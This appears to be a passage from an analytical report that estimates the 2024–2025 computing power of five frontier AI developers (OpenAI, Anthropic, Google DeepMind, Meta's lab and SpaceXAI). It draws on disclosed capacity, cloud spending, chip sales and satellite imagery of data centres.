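The same formula suggests that OpenAI's efficiency may rise more slowly in 2026. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's power would grow about 2.5× to 3× over the year, and inferred another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing power. If OpenAI's power tripled and all the new chips were GB300s, its fleet efficiency would rise 16%, from 917 to about 1,070 H100e per megawatt, and its computing power would grow about 3.5×. To reach 4×, the added chips would have to average about 1,375 H100e per megawatt, a fifth more than the GB300, so OpenAI would need to have many chips from a more efficient generation running before the end of the year.

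### Longer trends in energy efficiency

Two years of estimates for one company are too few to establish a trend, so it helps to compare them with longer records. The GB200 entered the market about four and a half years after the A100 and delivers 3.6 times as much computing power per megawatt of IT power, an improvement of about a third per year. Ending the comparison with the GB300 in mid-2025 lowers the rate to about 27%, because the GB300 improved on things other than computing power per megawatt. The end date matters this much because efficiency rises mainly when a new chip generation arrives.

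Trends in individual chips are similar. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of the leading AI chips doubled about every two years. That analysis predates large sales of Blackwell, measures 16-bit performance, and counts only the power of the chip, not that of the server and network around it.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) is the most detailed historical study of whole systems. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted leading-edge growth rates to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened.

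| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.5× | 2.4× to 2.7× |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6× to 2.2× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25× to 1.43× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5× to 1.8× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5× to 1.7× |

Performance grew 2.5× a year and power 2.0×, which would imply that efficiency grew 1.25× a year, somewhat less than the 1.34× in the table. Pilz and colleagues fitted each trend separately, so the rates don't have to multiply exactly. The range for power is also wide, and power growth of 1.9× a year would reconcile the figures.

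The power figures from Pilz and colleagues include cooling and electrical losses, so both better chips and better buildings could have raised performance per watt. Buildings contributed little because their PUE (total power divided by the power used by the computing equipment) was already close to its minimum of 1. Pilz and colleagues estimate that improvements in PUE added less than 5% a year. Efficiency rose mainly when operators adopted a new generation of chips, which supports Epoch AI's approach of estimating OpenAI's efficiency from the chips Nvidia was selling. But Pilz and colleagues had to estimate many systems' power from the chips they contained, so the two methods share some assumptions.

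Several differences complicate a comparison with OpenAI. Each supercomputer occupies a single campus, whereas OpenAI's total covers many sites. A developer can rent more sites without enlarging its biggest one, so its total can grow faster than the record for a single system. The study also covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and included government systems, which grew more slowly. The 16-bit performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7× a year. The rate rose to 3.0× when Pilz and colleagues used the fastest number format each chip supported, because many systems gained 8-bit arithmetic during the period.

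The largest system in the study, Colossus in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 MW. The record for IT power at one site has since grown faster than it did during the study period, at about 2.3× a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while efficiency at the largest sites has risen at about the same pace as before.

OpenAI differs from the historical trend in the same way. Its estimated fleet efficiency rose 1.33× a year, almost exactly the rate Pilz and colleagues found for leading supercomputers, but its power grew 3.1× a year, compared with 2.0× for the supercomputers. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew unusually fast because the company added electrical capacity so quickly, while its chips improved at about the usual rate.

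## Checking the estimate against cloud spending

OpenAI rents nearly all the chips it uses, so its cloud bills provide a second way to estimate its computing power. This method doesn't depend on what OpenAI means by a gigawatt:

H100e in use = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

An H100e-hour is the use of one H100e for one hour. At $2 per H100e-hour, renting one H100e for a year (8,760 hours) costs $17,520, so a developer that spends at a rate of $1 billion a year rents about 57,000 H100e.

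Epoch AI applied this method to reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The result for the end of 2025 almost matches the power-based estimate, but the result for the end of 2024 is about a third higher, so the spending method gives much slower growth in 2025.

### From yearly totals to year-end rates

Since a yearly bill reflects average capacity, the first step is to convert OpenAI's totals into spending rates at the end of each year.

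If the spending rate grows by a factor g during a year, at a steady percentage rate, then

rate at the start = the year's total × ln g ÷ (g − 1)

rate at the end = rate at the start × g

OpenAI's total cloud spending grew 2.4× from 2024 to 2025. If it grew at that pace throughout both years, it reached an annual rate of $10.2 billion at the end of 2024 and $24.5 billion at the end of 2025. The rate at the end of 2025 is 50% higher than the total for that year.

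Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether spending grew so steadily. The table shows other paths that fit the same two totals.

| Growth in spending rate during 2025 | Rate at end of 2024 | Rate at end of 2025 | Growth during 2024 needed to fit the $6.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | $12.0 billion | $21.6 billion | 3.5× |
| 2.4× | $10.2 billion | $24.5 billion | 2.4× |
| 3.2× | $8.6 billion | $27.6 billion | 1.6× |
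| 4.5× | $7.0 billion | $31.5 billion | 1.1× |

If growth was faster in 2025, it must have been slower in 2024. The last row is hard to believe because it implies that OpenAI's spending barely rose in a year when its electrical capacity tripled.

Anthropic's accounts show that computing spending can grow unevenly within a year. The company spent $2.33 billion on computing in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and $7.3 billion over the whole year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report on the company's draft prospectus. It therefore spent more than twice as much in the second half as in the first. OpenAI's revenue rose from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 to about $2 billion a month a year later, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified*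 (2026). This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's computing spending sped up too, because revenue and computing costs can move separately.

### Rental prices

OpenAI doesn't publish the prices it pays. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour in 2024, with a middle value of $1.95, because Anthropic probably got discounts for longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. OpenAI relied mostly on Nvidia's chips, so it may have paid somewhat more.

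If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, Epoch AI's results correspond to prices of about $2.30 at the end of 2024 and $1.70 at the end of 2025:

- End of 2024: $10.2 billion ÷ ($2.30 × 8,760) = about 506,000 H100e
- End of 2025: $24.5 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760) = about 1.64 million H100e

A drop of that size is plausible even if the price of renting an H100 didn't change, because Blackwell chips provide more computing power per dollar. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, a GB200 costs about $14,800 per H100e, compared with $26,000 for a Hopper chip. If rents were proportional to those prices and an H100 still rented for $2.30 an hour, a GB200 would cost about $1.31 per H100e-hour to rent. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, with 63% of its computing power in Blackwells, would average about $1.68 per H100e-hour.

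Publicly listed cloud prices would be a poor substitute for these estimates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated the cost of the computation used to train a model both from listed rental prices and from the estimated costs of the hardware and energy. Listed prices gave costs about twice as high on average. According to the study, they were likely to be too high because developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements. Dividing OpenAI's bill by a price that is double the true one would halve the estimated computing power. The two approaches gave similar growth rates, though.

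### The disagreement over 2025

The table compares the spending results with those from a nearly identical run of the power model described earlier.

| | From cloud spending | 90% range | From power | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 H100e | 297,000 to 773,000 | 384,000 H100e | 276,000 to 485,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1.64 million H100e | 1.14 to 2.41 million | 1.74 million H100e | 1.24 to 2.17 million |
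| Growth in 2025 | 3.2× | | 4.5× | |

Epoch AI estimates that the AI industry's stock of computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI's computing power grew 4.5×, its share of the world's total would have risen by about half during the year. If it grew 3.2×, OpenAI would have grown only slightly faster than the industry, and a modest error in either OpenAI's growth figure or the industry's could erase the difference.

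The spending method can't settle the question by itself. If the errors in its two year-end estimates are independent, the ranges in the table imply growth of about 1.8× to 5.9×. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the range is about 2.1× to 5.0×. Both ranges include the industry's growth and the estimate from power.

Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI directly disclosed its capacity at the end of each year. The spending method requires more assumptions to turn yearly totals into year-end rates and gives wider ranges. These are good reasons to give more weight to the power estimate, but the slower growth in spending still needs an explanation.

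The disagreement remains when capacity is measured in gigawatts instead of H100e. If capacity grew steadily, OpenAI's average rose 3.1×, from 0.36 GW in 2024 to 1.13 GW in 2025, while its cloud bill grew 2.4×. The company would have paid about $19 billion per gigawatt-year in 2024 and about $14 billion in 2025.

The 2025 price is reasonable. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the initial cost spread over five years, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, so the 2025 price would leave the cloud provider room for financing costs and profit. The 2024 price looks high by comparison.

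One possible explanation is that much of OpenAI's new capacity opened late in 2025. If everything it added that year had opened on 1 October, as in the earlier example, average capacity would have grown only 2.3×, and the price would have been about $17 billion to $18 billion per gigawatt in both years. OpenAI's power could then have more than tripled by the end of 2025 while its bill for the year grew only 2.4×. Its sites probably opened more gradually, so late openings could explain only part of the gap.

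Old contracts may explain the high price in 2024. If spending grew steadily, the power estimate for the end of that year implies that OpenAI paid about $3 per H100e-hour, which was high for a new rental at the time but typical in 2023. If OpenAI had rented many of its chips on long contracts signed in 2023, it would still have been paying the 2023 price, and dividing its bill by the 2024 price would overstate the number of chips.

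The end-2024 figure also affects estimated growth in 2024. The power method gives 103,000 H100e for the end of 2023. Combining that figure with the spending estimates for the next two years implies that OpenAI's computing power grew 4.9× in 2024 and 3.2× in 2025. That averages 4.0× a year, almost the same as with the power method alone. The spending data are therefore stronger evidence against the growth estimate for 2025 than against the two-year average. However, Epoch AI has no spending estimate for 2023 to check the starting point against.

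### Problems with the spending figures

The 2024 total depends partly on an assumption about accounting. Epoch AI based the total on reports in The Information and the New York Times that OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. The research figure was "amortized over 'multiple years'", meaning that OpenAI spread the cost across several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research computing in 2024.

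If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total for 2024 would be $7.8 billion, and growth in computing power in 2025 would fall from 3.2× to about 2.8×, assuming the same rental prices and steady growth in spending. If $1 billion was the full cost, the total would be $5.8 billion and growth would be about 3.8×. This accounting choice could explain much of the disagreement with the power method, or make it worse.

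OpenAI's leaked accounts are consistent with the reported bills but don't confirm them. TechSpot reports research and development costs of $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, and costs of revenue (mainly the cost of serving customers) of $2.65 billion and $7.5 billion. The total grew about 2.6×, close to the 2.4× for cloud spending. As expected, each year's total exceeds the cloud bill, because it also includes salaries and other expenses. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of the 2025 research and development spending, so computing was clearly a large part of it.

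Press reports of cloud spending can be fairly accurate. They put Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill at $6.8 billion, about 7% below the figure Freedom Bunker cites from the draft prospectus. An error of that size in OpenAI's figures would matter much less than uncertainty about prices or about growth within the year.

Bills may also include payments for capacity that isn't running yet. If 10% of OpenAI's 2025 bill was for capacity that opened in 2026, and its 2024 bill included no such payments, the spending method would overstate OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 and its growth that year. Correcting for this would lower the growth estimate to about 2.9×. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, though a company can sign a contract well before it pays.

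Cloud companies also charge for storage, ordinary processors and moving data. If these extras made up 15% of the bill in both years, OpenAI would have had 15% fewer H100e than estimated, but the growth factor would stay the same. If they fell from 25% of the bill to 10%, the growth factor for 2025 would be about 3.9× instead of 3.2×.

OpenAI's contracts cover so many years that no single market price describes what it pays. The investor Tunguz lists a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon and three deals with the cloud company CoreWeave that total $22.4 billion through 2029. Dividing each commitment by its length wouldn't give OpenAI's spending in 2025, because OpenAI signed the Amazon contract only in November of that year and Amazon planned to have all the capacity running by the end of 2026.

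Rental prices then rose by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Dividing OpenAI's spending at the end of 2025 by the higher price would give about 1.26 million H100e instead of 1.64 million, even though OpenAI's existing contracts probably protected it from much of the increase. New deals can cost far more than the average. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The price would be about $6 per H100e-hour if the deal covered only Colossus 1. The true price is lower because the deal also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

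### A hint in Nvidia's annual report

Nvidia's accounts provide another, weaker check. In *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, a section of its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia estimates that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself as an AI research and deployment company.

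Nvidia didn't say how much revenue it meant. Companies often disclose customers that account for at least 10% of their revenue, and Nvidia gave exact percentages for two direct customers, 22% and 14%. It gave none for the AI company, so the 10% threshold may not apply. Manufacturing Dive reported that Nvidia used similar wording in August 2025. Nvidia repeated the statement for the quarter to April 2026, again without a percentage.

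The power estimate is consistent with OpenAI accounting for about 10% of Nvidia's revenue. It implies that OpenAI's cloud providers installed about 268,000 Hopper chips and 435,000 GB200s for the company in 2025. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, those chips cost about $23 billion, or 11% of Nvidia's $215.9 billion in revenue for the year. The spending method implies that OpenAI added about 17% less computing power. With the same mix of chips, that would have cost about $19 billion, or 9% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia could reasonably call either amount "meaningful", so its statement supports the idea that OpenAI was a huge user of its chips but can't show whether OpenAI's computing power grew 3.2× or 4.5×.

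## Estimates for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its electrical capacity year by year. On 3 September 2026, Epoch AI released estimates for the other four, combining press reports of spending, a rival's guess, parent companies' chip purchases and satellite images.

Epoch AI's documentation gives each developer's computing power at the end of 2024 and 2025. Each growth factor in this section is the central estimate for 2025 divided by the one for 2024. Any 90% range given for a growth factor rests on the assumption that the errors in the two years are independent.

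### Anthropic

OpenAI's April 2026 memo to investors also estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. OpenAI wanted to show investors that it was ahead, so it had a reason to choose a low number for Anthropic. It was also guessing about another company's contracts, so even an unbiased estimate could be too high or too low.

Epoch AI uses the 1.4 GW figure but allows for a true IT power of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The range extends low enough to include most cases in which OpenAI meant facility power, since 1.4 GW at a PUE of 1.4 leaves 1.0 GW for computing equipment.

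Anthropic uses a wider variety of chips than OpenAI. It rents Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Trainium2, an AI chip designed by Amazon. A Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.66 H100e, and needs about 871 watts of IT power. That gives 754 H100e per megawatt, somewhat better than an H100 but much worse than a GB200. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's and Google's chips are similarly efficient on average, so it treats them as one group.

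| Chips | Share of IT power | IT power | H100e per MW | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 52% | 716 MW | 754 | 540,000 |
| Nvidia and TPU | 48% | 661 MW | 977 | 646,000 |
| Total | 100% | 1,377 MW | 861 | 1.19 million |

The 90% range for the total is 842,000 to 1.72 million H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of power in gigawatts, and little comes from the mix of chips. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% would lower the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

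Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, provides a check on the table's figure of 540,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the project's main campus, in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100e, and drew over 600 MW of IT power. Amazon has another large site, in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, which at least one industry analyst also assigns to Anthropic. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips at the two sites, a range that includes the table's figure.

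Amazon's figures are also compatible with this estimate. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 GW. If Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW, Anthropic was using about 58% of those chips, which is plausible for Trainium2's largest outside customer.

These checks make it very unlikely that Anthropic had much less than 500,000 H100e. They don't test the other half of the estimate, the 646,000 H100e of Nvidia and Google chips, which depends on OpenAI's memo being roughly right.

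#### Two methods for two years

Nobody has published a gigawatt figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so Epoch AI estimated its computing power from its spending. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI assumed that growth sped up during 2025 and estimated that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that pays for 209,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 145,000 to 298,000.

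Anthropic's computing power therefore grew about 5.7× in 2025, with a range of about 3.4× to 9.5×. This is the highest central estimate of the five developers, but it compares an estimate based on spending with one based on electrical power. For OpenAI, those two methods differed by about a third at the end of 2024. If Anthropic's starting estimate were off by that much, its growth could be anywhere from about 4× to 8×.

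Anthropic's reported spending grew only 2.7×, while its capacity grew 5.7×. Part of the difference is that yearly spending reflects average capacity over the year, whereas the 5.7× compares capacity at year-ends. Anthropic's reported bill for 2025 was also only 42% of OpenAI's, although its capacity was supposedly three-quarters as large.

#### Growth from spending alone

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, became public on 26 October, more than seven weeks after Epoch AI released its estimates. Press accounts of Anthropic's spending in 2024 and 2025 make it possible to estimate growth. The company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

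*Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and that its computing costs were four times those of the same quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware puts revenue in the 2026 quarter at $2.08 for every dollar of computing cost. Computing therefore cost about $5.6 billion then and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Subtracting these amounts from the half-year and full-year totals gives the rest of the table.

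| Period | Computing costs | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion |
| July to December 2025 | $5.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $3.4 billion | $13.5 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $5.6 billion | $22.3 billion |

If spending rose smoothly between these periods, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.3 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $12.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. That rate grew 3.8× over the year, well above the increase in yearly totals, because so much of the growth came late in 2025.

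The growth in computing power also depends on what happened to prices:

- If Anthropic paid $1.95 per H100e-hour at both dates, its computing power grew 3.8×, from 193,000 to 726,000 H100e.
- If its price fell by 26% to $1.44, the same percentage fall that OpenAI's spending implies, its computing power grew 5.1×, to about 980,000 H100e.
- For Anthropic to have had 1.19 million H100e, its price would have had to fall to about $1.19.

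A price of $1.19 is low but possible. OpenAI's disclosed capacity and estimated spending rate imply that it paid about $1.60, so Anthropic would have paid about a quarter less. Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips, which probably cost less to rent than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has similar performance.

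The biggest assumption in this calculation is that all the costs pay for chips. The costs also cover data-centre facilities, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). If those items took a growing share of the total, computing power grew more slowly than the calculation suggests. Payments for capacity that isn't running yet are a smaller concern, because Anthropic recognises these costs "as compute becomes available to us", according to the filing quoted by Tom's Hardware.

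Growth of 3.8× to 5.1× is a safer estimate than 5.7×, though the higher figure could still be right.

A separate report broadly supports the view that Amazon supplies a large share of Anthropic's computing power. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* relays writer Ed Zitron's claim that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion with Amazon in the first nine months of 2025. Anthropic's total computing costs over those months were probably $4.3 billion to $4.8 billion, so Amazon would have received 55% to 61% of the total. Amazon also rents out Nvidia chips, so this doesn't directly measure Trainium2's share.

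Anthropic's total also includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use when they sell access to Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's total probably leaves out chips used this way. Epoch AI counts these chips as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue. The chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. Removing them would affect the growth factor only if their share changed during the year.

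### Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) mostly use chips that belong to their parent companies. Neither parent says how many chips its lab gets. Epoch AI estimates each lab's computing power by multiplication:

lab's computing power = parent's chips × share in operation × lab's share

The count of the parent's chips is the best of the three inputs. Epoch AI infers it from sales reported by Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's TPUs), and from analysts' estimates and press reports of who bought the chips. Meta's own forecast provides some confirmation, since it matches the estimate that Meta had about 600,000 H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2024.

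Epoch AI's allowance for the deployment lag removes about 30% of each parent's stock.

| | Google, 2024 | Google, 2025 | Meta, 2024 | Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's chips (H100e) | 1.36 million | 4.98 million | 829,000 | 2.31 million |
| Share in operation | 71% | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Operating chips (H100e) | 960,000 | 3.42 million | 562,000 | 1.72 million |
| Lab's share | 44% | 46% | 45% | 52% |
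| Rented from cloud companies (H100e) | not modelled | not modelled | not modelled | 91,000 |
| Lab's computing power (H100e) | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 248,000 | 996,000 |
| 90% range (H100e) | 214,000 to 775,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 124,000 to 480,000 | 606,000 to 1.64 million |

The columns don't multiply exactly because each number is the median result of a simulation. The labs' shares are the least certain inputs, and estimating both requires separating frontier AI from a parent company's other AI work. Epoch AI acknowledges that this boundary is blurred.

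#### How much of Google's computing power DeepMind uses

Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's computing power for machine learning went to Google Cloud in 2025. Google Cloud rents chips to outside customers, but it also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI therefore treats the two halves separately, and assumes that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. This averages to 46% of Google's total computing power for machine learning, with a range of 32% to 67%.

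The 35% comes from a comparison with Anthropic. Google Cloud had perhaps 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Anthropic sold more AI services to businesses than Google did and probably used less than 1 million H100e to run its models. Google's business customers therefore probably needed no more than 1 million H100e, or half of Google Cloud's total.

The 57% depends partly on Google's accounts. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported spending $16.76 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which are mainly shared AI research and development. That is not far below the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development. DeepMind also gets computing power more cheaply, since it mostly uses Google's own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for research and development alone.

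SemiAnalysis has estimated that training for DeepMind took about 40% of Google's computing power. That is hard to reconcile with giving half to Google Cloud, because only 10% would be left for all of Google's own other uses, including consumer versions of Gemini, advertising, search and maps. Those uses are also the best argument for a lower DeepMind share, since Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and probably needs a lot of AI computing power.

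Even less information is available for 2024, because Google did not publish its split between cloud and internal use. Epoch AI applied its estimate of DeepMind's 2025 share to 2024 with a wider range, and called the result "a fairly unprincipled guess".

DeepMind's computing power grew an estimated 3.8×, with a range of about 1.7× to 8.3×. Almost all of that estimated growth comes from the 3.6× growth in Google's operating chips, because Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind had nearly the same share of them in both years. DeepMind's computing power would have grown 5.5× if its share had been 30% in 2024, or 2.7× if it had been 60%.

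Alphabet-level spending, one of the few signs of how DeepMind itself grew, rose only 1.6×, from $10.5 billion in 2024. It includes salaries and corporate costs, and newer chips provide more computing power for the same money, so computing power could still have grown 3.8×. But the spending doesn't support the idea that DeepMind outgrew the rest of Google.

#### How much of Meta's computing power its lab uses

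Meta's main competing use for AI chips is its recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Better recommendations directly increase the revenue of an advertising business that takes in over $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give these systems a lot of computing power.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI. This limits MSL's share less than it seems to, because capital spending includes much besides AI. For example, if 70% of the spending was for all AI and 49% was for generative AI, generative AI would still account for 70% of the AI spending.

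Outside estimates are closer to half. Industry commentators on a mid-2025 podcast guessed that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis assigns MSL about half of the computing power Meta added that year. Epoch AI chose a central share of 52%, with a range of 33% to 81%, and called the choice "pretty rough".

For 2024, before MSL existed under that name, the main evidence is a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta said it would use to train frontier models. That is 18% of the 562,000 H100e in operation. Epoch AI's range for the lab's share starts at 25%, so Epoch AI assumes that Meta also used many other chips for frontier work. This is likely, since Meta had announced two more training clusters of 24,000 H100s each, although it may have merged them into the larger one.

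Meta had also begun to rent capacity. The deals reported in 2025 add up to $7 billion to $8 billion a year, but little of that capacity was running by December. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 imply that Meta was paying it at most $800 million a year, about a third of what their contract would eventually bring in annually. Epoch AI's model includes a 25% chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was running at the end of 2025.

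MSL's growth factor is 4.0×, with a range of about 1.7× to 9.3×. Meta's operating chips grew 3.1×. The rest comes from Epoch AI's assumptions that the lab's share rose from 45% to 52% and that rented chips added another tenth. A rising share is plausible because Meta spent 2025 hiring AI researchers at enormous cost and promised them plenty of computing power, but nobody outside Meta has measured the increase. If the share had also been 52% in 2024, growth would have been 3.4×. If it had been 25% that year, growth would have been about 7×.

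### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI owns most of the computing power it uses, and in 2024 and 2025 nearly all of that was on two campuses, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, near Memphis, Tennessee. This makes its chips much easier to count. Epoch AI assumes that SpaceXAI used every chip at both sites until Anthropic began renting capacity there in May 2026.

#### Measuring a data centre from outside

Epoch AI starts with satellite images. A large AI data centre has cooling equipment around it or on its roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish it from a warehouse. A series of images shows when builders cleared the land, finished the roofs and installed the cooling.

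The cooling equipment gives an estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans, and then uses the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the building implies almost exactly the same capacity.

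The method isn't always so accurate. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be twice or half the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which is impossible for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, whose cooling equipment is hard to see from above, so Amazon sites are harder to check this way.

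Air-quality permits provide separate evidence of a data centre's power capacity. Data centres usually need one for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and how much power each can supply. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site, though at the largest sites they increasingly cover only part of the load. Permits also describe plans, which may change.

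A company's own count of its chips is better evidence than cooling or permits because it gives computing power directly. When Epoch AI has such a count, it can use the cooling and permits to check it.

#### Colossus 1 and 2

SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer, has published chip counts for both campuses. The main uncertainty is when each group of chips started running.

| Group of chips | In operation by | H100e |
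|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 Hoppers | September 2024 | 100,000 |
| Colossus 1, second 100,000 Hoppers | February 2025 | 100,000 |
| Colossus 1, 30,000 Blackwells | End of 2025 | 76,000 |
| Colossus 2, first 110,000 Blackwells | October 2025 | 278,000 |
| Colossus 2, second 110,000 Blackwells | April 2026 | 278,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that two-thirds of Colossus 1's second group of chips was running at the end of 2024, bringing the site's total to 167,000 H100e. It adds 34,000 H100e for chips the company rented elsewhere, including 20,000 H100s from Oracle used to train Grok 2. Its central estimate for the company is 203,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 171,000 to 237,000.

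A year later, the groups that were certainly running came to 554,000 H100e, and rented chips added about 61,000, for a total of 615,000. Epoch AI gives this total in its announcement, with a range of 551,000 to 700,000. Its documentation instead gives 635,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000, and includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second group was already running. Satellite images suggest it wasn't, since Epoch AI still saw capacity for only the first group in January 2026.

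SpaceX's filings put the two campuses at about 1.0 GW on 31 March 2026, which allows another check on the chip counts. At the IT power per chip used in the OpenAI estimate, all five groups together would draw about 830 MW. If the 1.0 GW is facility power, the PUE would be 1.2, a normal value. Without the second group at Colossus 2, the chips would draw only 580 MW and the PUE would be an implausible 1.7. The chip counts fit the company's power figure, provided that group was mostly running by the end of March.

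The number of rented chips is the least certain part of the estimate. SpaceX's prospectus combines cloud computing costs with other infrastructure costs, so Epoch AI could only set rough limits of 30,000 to 120,000 H100e for 2025. Even the upper limit is less than a fifth of the total.

SpaceXAI's computing power grew 3.0× or 3.1× in 2025, depending on which of the two estimates is right, with a range of about 2.5× to 3.9×. Its chips arrive in such large groups that a few months' difference in timing affects this figure more than any error in counting them. If the second group at Colossus 2 had been fully running on 31 December, growth would have been 4.4×.

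### The five developers compared

The table grades the evidence for each developer's growth in 2025, which isn't always as good as the evidence for its size. A strong grade means direct evidence of the developer's own capacity covers both years. A weak grade means the growth factor depends mostly on an assumption about how a parent company divides its chips. Computing power is in thousands of H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets.

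| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth | Evidence for the growth factor | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 (276–485) | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 4.5× | Its own gigawatt figures for both years, though cloud spending suggests 3.2× | Fairly strong |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 5.7× | Spending for 2024 and a rival's power estimate for 2025; spending alone suggests 3.8× to 5.1× | Moderate |
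| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 3.8× | Google's chip purchases, with a nearly constant share assumed for the lab | Weak |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,638) | 4.0× | Meta's chip purchases, with a rising share assumed for the lab | Weak |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 615 (551–700) or 635 (587–787) | 3.0× or 3.1× | Published chip counts at two sites, with satellite images for the timing | Strong |

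## Measuring the industry's total computing power

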